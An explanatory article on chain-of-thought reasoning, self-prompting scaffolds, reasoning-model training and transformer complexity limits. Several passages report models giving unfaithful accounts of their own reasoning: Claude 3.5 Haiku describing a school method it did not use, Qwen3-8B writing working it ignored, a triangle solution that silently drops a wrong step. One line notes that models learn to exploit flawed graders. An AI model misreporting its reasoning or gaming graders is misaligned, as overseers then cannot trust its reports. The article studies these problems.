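# Iterative self-prompting and chain-of-thought scaffolding: what a model's written reasoning shows and where it misleads

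## What happens when a language model reads its own output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces words likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. On many problems, the models do better when they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call that intermediate text a *chain of thought*. It can sit inside one long answer, or a program called a *scaffold* can spread the work over many calls to the model, feeding the output of each call into the next. Giving a model its own output in this way is called *self-prompting*. In either case, the text tends to look like a person's working on paper. Researchers disagree about whether it records how the model got its answer, though many readers assume it does. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a model can read as it writes each word.

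### Tokens, passes and context

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To get the next token, a computer runs the network once over all the text so far, in what is called a *forward pass*. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. At each position in the text, every layer collects information from that position and earlier ones (called attention), then transforms that information. The network uses the last layer's output at the last token to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one.

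Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran many of their experiments on Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model with 94 layers. Each pass goes through all 94, whether the next token is an obvious "the" or the first digit of the answer to a hard multiplication problem. In their description, billions of computations and thousands of internal vectors then collapse into a single output token.

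Each token the model produces joins the *context*, which is all the text the model can read at that point, including the user's question, any instructions, and whatever the model has written so far. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The model therefore reads its own output whenever it gives an answer longer than one token. Asking for intermediate steps makes the same process run more times before the answer begins.

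Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the only change between one pass and the next is one more token in the context. But attention reads the internal vectors at earlier positions as well as the tokens themselves, and those vectors can hold results that no token spells out. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found such results in a tiny two-layer network that multiplied four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Its first layer stored products of pairs of digits at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved them when the network wrote the answer.

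This kind of storage is limited because a layer can read only what the layers below it have computed at earlier positions. The lower layers of the next pass can use a result computed near the top of the stack only if the model writes it into the context as a token.

The model also keeps no separate record of which text it wrote. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, points out that if a researcher stops a model halfway, changes a line of its working and restarts it, the model cannot tell the altered line from its own. Many experiments on written reasoning depend on this.

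### One product, worked twice

If a prompt asks for 47 × 86 and demands only the answer, 4,042, the model has to write the leftmost digit first, even though that digit depends on nearly everything else. The school method gives 42 units (7 × 6), 80 tens (4 × 6 plus 7 × 8) and 32 hundreds (4 × 8). Carrying 4 tens from the units makes 84 tens, and carrying 8 hundreds from the tens makes 40 hundreds. This second carry changes the leftmost digit from 3 to 4.

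Bai and colleagues put the rule in general form. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, and let sₖ be the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k. Then

- digit k of the answer is (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, and
- the carry rₖ is (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down, starting from a carry of zero.

Digit k depends on every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k, and because of carries, the leading digits can depend on all the products.

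Even when a model writes only the answer to a multiplication problem, it usually needs more than one forward pass. Most products of two-digit numbers are not single tokens, according to *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), so a model might write "404" and then "2", or one digit at a time. Later passes can read the earlier digits but can't change them, even if they are wrong.

Now let the model write "47 × 80 = 3,760; 47 × 6 = 282; 3,760 + 282 = 4,042".

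| The model is about to write | What it can read beyond the question | What is left to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 4,042, at once | nothing | four digit products, their sums and the carries |
| 3,760 | "47 × 80 =" | 47 times a single digit, and a zero |
| 282 | the first partial product, and "47 × 6 =" | 47 times a single digit |
| 4,042, after the steps | both partial products | one addition |

The pass that begins the final answer can read 3,760 and 282, so it only has to add them. Long multiplication on paper works the same way. Each step involves only two digits and a carry, as *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) observes, because the rest is written down.

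A demonstration in *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how such models work, shows errors that written steps can prevent. With only the question in its prompt, a model got one of three products right. It gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 (the answer is 26,611) and 378 × 64 as 24,072 (it is 24,192). Both mistakes are in the middle digits, where most of the products and carries combine. Bai and colleagues found that networks trained only on questions and answers also failed to learn the middle digits. When the prompt included a worked, step-by-step method, the model in the demonstration got all three products right. Three problems are too few to prove much, and the worked method gave the model a procedure as well as a place to write intermediate results.

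Current models don't need written steps to multiply 47 by 86. Baherwani and colleagues asked thirteen models to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without written steps. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right and Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3%, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8% and GPT-5.2 got 33.2%. Whether a model needs written steps therefore depends on the model as well as the problem.

### Three kinds of text that look alike

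The sentence "I multiplied 47 by 80, then by 6, and added" could reach a reader in three ways.

A language model may write a chain of thought before its answer. That text is then in the context when the model produces the answer, so it could affect the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. But Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that steps can come first in the text and still have no causal role in what follows. Some models, known as *reasoning models*, routinely write a long chain of thought because their developers trained them to with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. Kambhampati and colleagues note that in the usual training method, the reward depends on the final answer,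 and nothing guarantees that the steps are correct.

The model could also write the same sentence afterwards, when a user asks for an explanation. By then 4,042 is already in the context, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such explanations deserve doubt because a model generates them the same way as any other text, with no special access to how it made the earlier prediction.

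Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Although the tracing method captures only part of what the network computes, the process it revealed was very different from the one the model described. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

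Or the sentence could come from a summary of reasoning that the user never sees. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its current documentation, says that the text Claude's interface displays as thinking is never the raw chain of thought. A different model writes it as a summary, and recent models show nothing by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the company also shows users its models' reasoning only in summarised form, and Google describes its "thought summaries" as synthesised versions of the raw thoughts. Some models with downloadable weights reveal more. DeepSeek's R1 shows its full chain, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the unedited reasoning of its own open models. A summary may differ from the chain of thought, which may itself differ from the model's computation.

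Hidden reasoning also makes a model's explanations less trustworthy when a user asks for them. In the multi-step conversation described in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the system keeps the visible text from each step and discards the reasoning tokens. If the user later asks how the model got its answer, the model has to reply without access to the reasoning it wrote.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

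A true account of a model's reasoning is usually called *faithful*. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the standard definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), before chain-of-thought prompting. They called an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Lanham and colleagues later applied the definition to chains of thought. Both properties are separate from whether the answer is correct, as four versions of the multiplication show.

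| Answer | Account | What the model writes | What produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | true | 3,760 + 282 = 4,042 | the model added the two partial products |
| right | untrue | 3,760 + 282 = 4,042 | the model recalled 4,042 and did not use the partial products |
| wrong | true | 47 × 6 = 272, so 3,760 + 272 = 4,032 | the slip in 47 × 6 |
| wrong | untrue | 47 × 6 = 382, so 3,760 + 382 = 4,142 | the user had remarked that the answer was probably 4,142 |

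The first two rows contain the same text, so a reader can't tell them apart, and the second does occur. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had three small models multiply two-digit numbers with the partial products written out. To find out whether a model used the partial products, they altered one and checked whether the total changed to match. They then trained a probe (a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity) to distinguish the two cases. Qwen3-8B wrote coherent working and used it in 58.4% of cases. In another 23.6%, the working was just as coherent, but the probe indicated that the model had recalled the total directly. The probes were 83% to 91% accurate on new examples, so these shares are estimates.

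Sometimes the problem is visible in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It miscalculates the third side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, for the perimeter without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but following the written steps would give a different one.

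Jacovi and Goldberg had practical reasons for separating faithfulness from plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but untrue may be the worst outcome. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the demand for user-friendly products favours convincing explanations, possibly over true ones. To keep the two separate, Jacovi and Goldberg also rejected two tests of faithfulness. People should not judge it by how good an explanation looks, since anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor should they judge it by whether the model's answer is correct, because an explanation can faithfully describe how the model made a mistake.

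Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will depart from the computation in some cases. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not mention every internal operation, but their standard is firmer. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, and they must leave out no critical cause. They list sound reasoning as a fourth condition and then relax it, since a model can itself reason badly, as in the third row of the table. In practice, most experiments measure how often a given model's steps pass a given test on a given task, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg asked for.

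### Three views and where they part

On one view, written steps are working memory, and on hard problems the answer depends on them. A second view, which Barez and colleagues defend in a moderate form, is that the steps are often an explanation made up after the fact, for an answer the model reached by other means. Kambhampati and colleagues hold a third, that intermediate text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. These views need not exclude each other, and Qwen3-8B's multiplications look like working memory on some problems and explanation on others. They do lead to different expectations on questions that experiments can address:

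- Does the answer change when someone changes the written steps? It should if the steps are working memory, and should not if they only justify an answer already reached. If the text helps without meaning what it says, wrong or irrelevant steps might serve nearly as well as good ones.
- When does a model settle on its answer, before the steps, during them or at the end?
- Do the steps disclose what moved the answer, including things a model has no good reason to follow, such as a user's guess?
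- How much can a model work out without writing anything down? The more it can, the less the written steps have to carry.
- When a model goes back over its own work, does it correct its errors or build on them?
- Can training make written steps more faithful, or does it only make them look that way?

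## How scaffolds feed a model's output back to it

Some methods for making a model read its own output add a single sentence to the prompt. Others are programs that run for hours. Nearly all of them fit one loop:

```
store = question and instructions
repeat:
    prompt = text chosen from store
    output = model(prompt)
    result = outcome of any search, program or test the output calls for
    store  = store + output + result
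until the output contains an answer or the steps run out
```

When a model writes one long answer, a version of this loop runs token by token, with the context as the store. A scaffold lets a developer change every line of the loop. The program can leave text out of the next prompt, insert text the model did not write, or run several copies of the loop in parallel.

The methods differ in what the model reads back, who or what selects it, and whether new information comes from outside. A model that reads only its own words can draw new conclusions, but it can't pick up a fact missing from both its training and its prompt.

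| Method | What the model reads back | What selects it | New information from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of steps | everything it has written so far | nothing, since all of it stays | no |
| Vote over several chains | within each chain, that chain only | a program counts the final answers | no |
| Decomposition | its answers to earlier sub-questions | a program, following the model's own list | only if sub-questions go to a search engine |
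| Search over partial solutions | the most promising partial solutions | the model rates them and a program keeps the best | no |
| Draft, critique and revision | a draft and comments on it | the model or an outside test | only with an outside test |
| Retrieval between steps | its steps and the documents found | the model's text serves as the search query | yes |
| Open-ended agent | recent steps, results and notes | the model and the program together | yes |

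### One chain of steps

The large models of 2021 could write short programs but often could not predict what those programs would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to models having to answer in one forward pass. They let models write intermediate steps in a *scratchpad* before answering. To teach a model addition, they trained it on text with the school method written out. For 29 + 57, the steps are: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. At test time, the model wrote such steps itself and took them as input for what it wrote next.

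When asked to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, a large model with four examples in its prompt got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it worked out each term. Working out each term also raised the score of a smaller model trained on the task, from 31.8% to 50.7%.

Python programs took more effort because the model had to write down each line as the program ran it, along with the value of every variable afterward. After training on only 374 tasks, the model solved 5.1% of test tasks with a scratchpad and 10.3% without one. With far more training traces, the scratchpad model solved 26.6%. The entire trace was also correct on 24.6% of tasks, so a right output seldom came with a wrong trace. Nye and colleagues also tested whether the steps helped only as extra training. They trained models to add with a scratchpad, then retrained them to answer directly, and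 saw no significant benefit from the earlier practice, so the models had to write the steps when answering.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect with no training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a few sentences of working and an answer, followed by the new question. The model continued the pattern. In one problem, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but with worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

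On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of a GPT-3 model from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models gained little or got worse, and they tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. For example, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%.

The wording of the examples mattered as well. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy was 99.6% with examples written by one person and 71.4% with examples written by another. Correcting the model's arithmetic from outside made less difference. When a program recalculated each equation in PaLM's chains and carried the corrected result into later equations, accuracy on GSM8K rose only to 58.6%, so most of the remaining errors were not arithmetic mistakes.

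Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which the largest LaMDA model had reached the right answer, and the steps were correct in 48 of them. Correct steps are only weak evidence that the model used them to reach its answer, and the researchers left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

The worked examples turned out to be optional. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used the sentence "Let's think step by step" and two calls:

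1. The first prompt contains the question and the sentence. The model writes its reasoning.
2. The second prompt contains the question, the sentence, all of that reasoning, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the phrase.

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that need several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Giving the model eight worked examples instead led to higher accuracy on GSM8K, at 48.7%. On a test of everyday common sense, the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

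Even this small scaffold affects the answer in ways the reader won't see. If the second call on an arithmetic problem returns "probably 375 and 376", the program reports only the first number, 375.

### Several chains, or several ways to continue one

An error in one step of a chain of thought usually leads to a wrong answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of these methods, points out that neither a chain of thought nor a scratchpad checks the move from one step to the next or keeps alternatives available.

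The simplest way to get alternative chains of reasoning is to ask the same question many times. The program picks each token partly at random, so the model writes a different chain each time. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected forty chains per question, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

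Voting assumes that right chains will agree on an answer while wrong ones scatter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can succeed even when a model is right only 30% of the time. Out of forty chains, about twelve would vote for the right answer, which is enough to win if the other 28 spread over ten different mistakes. If most of the 28 share one mistake, that mistake wins. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the chain. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong chains.

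When a scaffold takes a vote among several chains of thought, the model writes each chain without seeing the others. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, does feed alternatives back to the model. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number once. GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought solved 4% of the games, according to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023).

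*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) splits each game into three steps, one equation per step. Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13:

1. The model proposes several first equations. One might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another might be 13 × 10 = 130, which leaves 4, 9 and 130.
2. In separate calls, the model rates each remainder as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The numbers 4, 9 and 130 can't make 24.
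3. The program keeps the five best candidates and asks the model to continue each. From 4, 4 and 10 it can write 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
4. After another round of rating, 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the game.

The final solution reads like a single line of thought, but the model also wrote many equations that the program discarded. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about seventy partial solutions per game, with several model calls for each. Later work has looked for more efficient searches. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the game with about 15,300 tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts needs.

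### Splitting a problem

Chains of thought also tend to fail on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model split the problem first and then solve the parts in order. One of their tasks is to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the calls go as follows:

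1. The model reads an example of splitting and writes the shorter lists: "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning".
2. It reads worked examples and the list "think, machine", and writes "ke".
3. It reads the same examples, the previous list with its answer "ke", and the full list. It only has to find the last letter of "learning" and add it, which gives "keg".

On lists of twelve words, a GPT-3 model got none right when it answered directly, 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 74.0% with least-to-most prompting. Adding examples raised chain-of-thought accuracy to at most 38.4%. The gap was larger on SCAN, a test in which a model turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands that needed longer sequences than the usual training examples, accuracy was 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting.

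Most of the remaining errors on the word lists came from joining letters. In one case, the model had "dte" from the earlier words and needed to add "w", but it wrote "dte" again. A later call starts from the earlier answer, so the "w" would also be missing from the answer for every longer list.

A model can know two facts but fail to combine them to answer a question. Press and colleagues documented this *compositionality gap* in GPT-3 models in 2022, measuring it as the share of examples in which a model gets both single steps right but the combined question wrong. For example, a model might correctly name a book's author and give that author's year of birth, but fail when asked what year the book's author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the gap in newer models too.

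Press and colleagues also proposed *self-ask*, in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, contrast self-ask with least-to-most prompting because self-ask splits the question and answers the parts in one run. A scaffold can also pause the model after each follow-up question and insert an answer from a search engine.

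### Critique and revision

A program can also ask a model to comment on a finished draft. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, the same model writes a draft, comments on it, and then uses the draft and comments to write a new version. The program repeats the commenting and rewriting until the comments call for no more changes or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

Reflexion (2023) has a model attempt the same task repeatedly. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with that note in the prompt. Evidence of the failure can come from outside the model, as when a program crashes.

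In principle, the source of the criticism matters a great deal. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish outside checkers, some of which come with guarantees, from a language model checking its own work, which they call problematic. An outside checker that explains its verdict can also give the model new information. Without an outside checker, every comment comes from the network that wrote the draft, and whether those comments correct errors or add to them has to be tested.

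### Looking things up between steps

Retrieving documents with a single search, using the user's question as the query, can miss what a second step needs. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster. Its Wikipedia page does not give the country, and only someone who knows that Mack Rides made it would think to look up that company.

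Their method, IRCoT, keeps only the first sentence the model writes in each call and uses it as the next search query. It stops when that sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps. The table uses illustrative model text to show how a plain chain, a decomposition and IRCoT might handle the question.

| Method and call | What the model reads | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain, only call | the question | "Lost Gravity was made by Mack Rides. Mack Rides is a German company. The answer is Germany." |
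| Decomposition, call 1 | the question, with a request to split it | "Which company made Lost Gravity? In what country does that company build its rides?" |
| Decomposition, call 2 | the first sub-question | "Mack Rides." |
| Decomposition, call 3 | the first sub-question, "Mack Rides", and the second sub-question | "Germany." |
| IRCoT, call 1 | the question and paragraphs about Lost Gravity | "Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides." |
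| IRCoT, call 2 | all of the above, and paragraphs about Mack Rides | "Mack Rides is a company from Germany." |
| IRCoT, call 3 | all of the above, and any further paragraphs found | "So the answer is: Germany." |
| IRCoT, final call | the question and the collected paragraphs | a new chain of thought and the answer |

The plain chain and the decomposition both take the company's name from the model's memory. If the name is wrong, the next step looks up the wrong company in the same memory, and the text reads just as smoothly. With IRCoT, a reader can check the name against a document.

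In IRCoT, the model writes sentences that guide a search for paragraphs. Khot and colleagues could have taken the answer from those sentences, but they got better results by discarding them and having the model start again from the collected paragraphs. A user who reads the search steps as the reasoning behind the answer is reading text that was not in the final call's input.

With GPT-3, the method raised scores for overlap with the correct answer by 7 to 13 points on three of four question sets. It made no difference on the fourth, where the model did about as well without documents. Even when documents help on average, a document in the prompt may not have influenced a particular answer.

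IRCoT follows a fixed rule for when to search, but *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model decide. The model writes a *thought*, such as "I need to search x, find y, then find z", and then an *action*, such as a command to search Wikipedia. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the context as an *observation*. For the roller coaster, the model could search for Lost Gravity, read the name of its maker, search for Mack Rides, and finish with "Germany". A thought changes only the context. If cₜ is the context at step t and âₜ is a thought, the next context is cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

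With PaLM 540B, ReAct beat a plain chain of thought at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read 200 of the model's attempts at these questions to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the plain chain's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% of the plain chain's. ReAct's reasoning errors included loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful. The best scores came from combining the two methods, for example by switching to a vote among several plain chains when ReAct ran out of steps.

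The thoughts seemed to help most in a text game set in a simulated household. With the best set of examples, the model completed 71% of its tasks when the examples included thoughts and 45% when they showed only actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in experiments on the same game, performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on the content of the thoughts or on mixing them with actions. Changes as small as a synonym could hurt performance. The two results are compatible, since removing all the thoughts can lower a score even if their meaning was not what helped.

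ReAct's actions differ from its thoughts because a search command has the same effect however we interpret it, and anyone can read the log to see which pages the program fetched. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore exclude such commands from their criticism of intermediate text.

Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, applied the same loop to open-ended goals. The user typed a goal, and on each turn GPT-4 wrote its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of itself and one command, such as a web search or a change to a file. The program ran the command, added the result to the store and called the model again. The loop had no set number of steps and ended when the model issued a command to finish or the user stopped it.

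### The loop moves into the model

In all these scaffolds, a developer decides when the model should split a problem, check its work or try something else. Reinforcement learning offered a way to train the model to do these things within one long answer. Nye and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that developers could reward a model for correct answers and let it learn how to use its scratchpad.

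*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents how this worked in practice. Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a base model and had no human-written reasoning to copy. A short template told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

- an accuracy reward, if the final answer matched the known one or, for code, passed a set of tests
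- a format reward, for putting the reasoning between the right markers.

Neither part depended on whether the steps were true. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to grade the work because, in its experience, models learn to exploit the flaws of such graders.

For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. Output i received a reward rᵢ, and the training procedure turned this into a score relative to the group:

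Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25, ignoring the format reward, and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far the model can move at once. Because the score applies to the whole output, training reinforces any mistakes in an output that still reaches the right answer, and discourages sound steps in one that ends in a wrong answer.

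On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking a vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its outputs also grew much longer and began to include steps that scaffolds had previously supplied. In one example, while solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squared both sides, continued for a while, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again from the original equation without a program prompting it to. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this kind of training as moving the checking half of "generate and test" into the generator. An outside checker is present during training, but when a user asks a question, the model writes its draft, doubts and revision with no outside check on whether the doubts are justified.

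R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added example chains in a conversational style and a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. In a later stage, a model trained on preferences judged R1's helpfulness from its final summary alone, while another judged the safety of the whole output, including the reasoning. Training therefore directly shaped the language, style and safety of R1's chain of thought. On mathematics and code, the main reward still depended on the final answer. Readers may find R1's reasoning clearer than R1-Zero's, but that clarity isn't a reason to trust it more.

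### Notes and summaries

Even with models trained to reason, the agents of 2025 and 2026 typically still use a scaffold much like ReAct's, a loop in which the model writes a long chain of thought, issues a command, reads the result and continues. Nye and colleagues had to limit their scratchpads to 512 tokens, and DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 65,536, but an agent that works on a large program for hours can fill any context. Long before the context is full, a growing workspace can become hard for a model to use reliably, according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*.

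One remedy is to keep notes in a file outside the context. The scaffold gives the model commands for reading and writing files, and the model records its plan, what it has finished and what it has learned. A later call, or a new instance of the model with an empty context, can read the file and continue the work.

The other remedy is to summarise the history, which developers often call *compaction*. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the work so far. It then starts a new context with the summary in place of the full history, often along with the latest messages or files. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this automatically.

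Both remedies change the last line of the loop, so the store no longer grows by simple addition and the model helps decide what its later calls will read. Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite, sees three failures, and suspects that all three come from the way the program reads dates. If its summary records "three tests fail because of the date reader", its guess appears in the next context as a fact. The test output that might have raised doubts is gone unless the agent runs the tests again. If the summary also leaves out a failed repair, the agent may try it again.

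The agent's later work depends on these notes, but not on explanations it writes for the user. The notes can still be wrong about why the agent did something. To find out what happened, a person can compare them with the scaffold's log of commands and results, if the developer kept one.

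## The view that written steps are working memory

On the working-memory view, a model uses its chain of thought within a single long answer the way an agent uses notes. If a problem needs more successive steps than the network can perform in one pass, the model can solve it only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Much of the support for this view comes from mathematics.

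### Five cups

Five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row and are swapped two at a time. The task is to give their final order.

| Swap | Places exchanged | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | C D A E B |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | B D A E C |

A model that writes out the third column only has to copy the last arrangement with two letters switched for each swap. Swap 500 takes no more work than swap 1, provided the model can find its place in the list. A model that has to give the final order immediately must combine all the swaps within its layers.

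It can't do this by counting how often each swap occurs, because the order of the swaps matters. The first two swaps in the table give BECDA, but in the opposite order they give EACDB. If every move shifted the whole row along by some number of places, with the cups at the end moving round to the front, the order wouldn't matter. The model could then add up the shifts, which a network can do all at once, even for a long list.

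Combining the swaps in pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, is quicker than handling them one at a time. Each round halves the number left, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the series, while the number of layers in a network is fixed.

### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with *circuits*. A circuit is a set of simple gates wired together, in which each gate turns some bits into one output bit. Its *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the longest path from an input to the output. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what this theory implies for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. The class that matters most is called TC⁰. A problem belongs to it if circuits of the following kind can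 solve it:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The size is polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each of the first two and the last can take any number of inputs. A majority gate is a type of threshold gate that outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1.

A circuit like this gets wider as the input grows, but never deeper. It can still do a lot, because majority gates can count. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that sorting, multiplication and division are all in TC⁰. Written steps help many models to multiply, but in theory one pass is enough, so the working-memory view can't rest on products like 47 × 86.

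*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that whatever a transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with fixed depth and majority gates. A small circuit can do the job of each part of each layer, and joining these circuits gives one circuit for the whole forward pass. Its depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed. It uses majority gates because attention averages over all positions.

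The proof assumes that the network stores each number in roughly log n bits, enough to represent a position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. According to *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), transformers have this limit because they are highly parallel, which also makes it possible to train them at massive scale. Another design that could be trained at that scale would probably have similar limits.

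The cup problem appears to be outside TC⁰. It belongs to NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of n, like the rounds of pairing. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹, which most theorists think is impossible. But with four or fewer cups, the problem breaks down into counting problems that shallow circuits can solve.

### What written steps add

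Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Let t(n) be the number of steps allowed for an input of length n. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

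TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the set a transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens before the answer. The left side means that one written token can do the work of one machine step. The right side limits how much more than that a token can do.

| Written tokens, for input length n | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| none | some or all of TC⁰ |
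| about log n (ten for a thousand-token input) | still nothing outside TC⁰ |
| about n | the cup problem, and anything else a Turing machine solves in about n steps |
| any fixed power of n | exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| no limit | anything a computer can solve at all |

The second row comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. Merrill and Sabharwal had given a looser limit for that row but found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.

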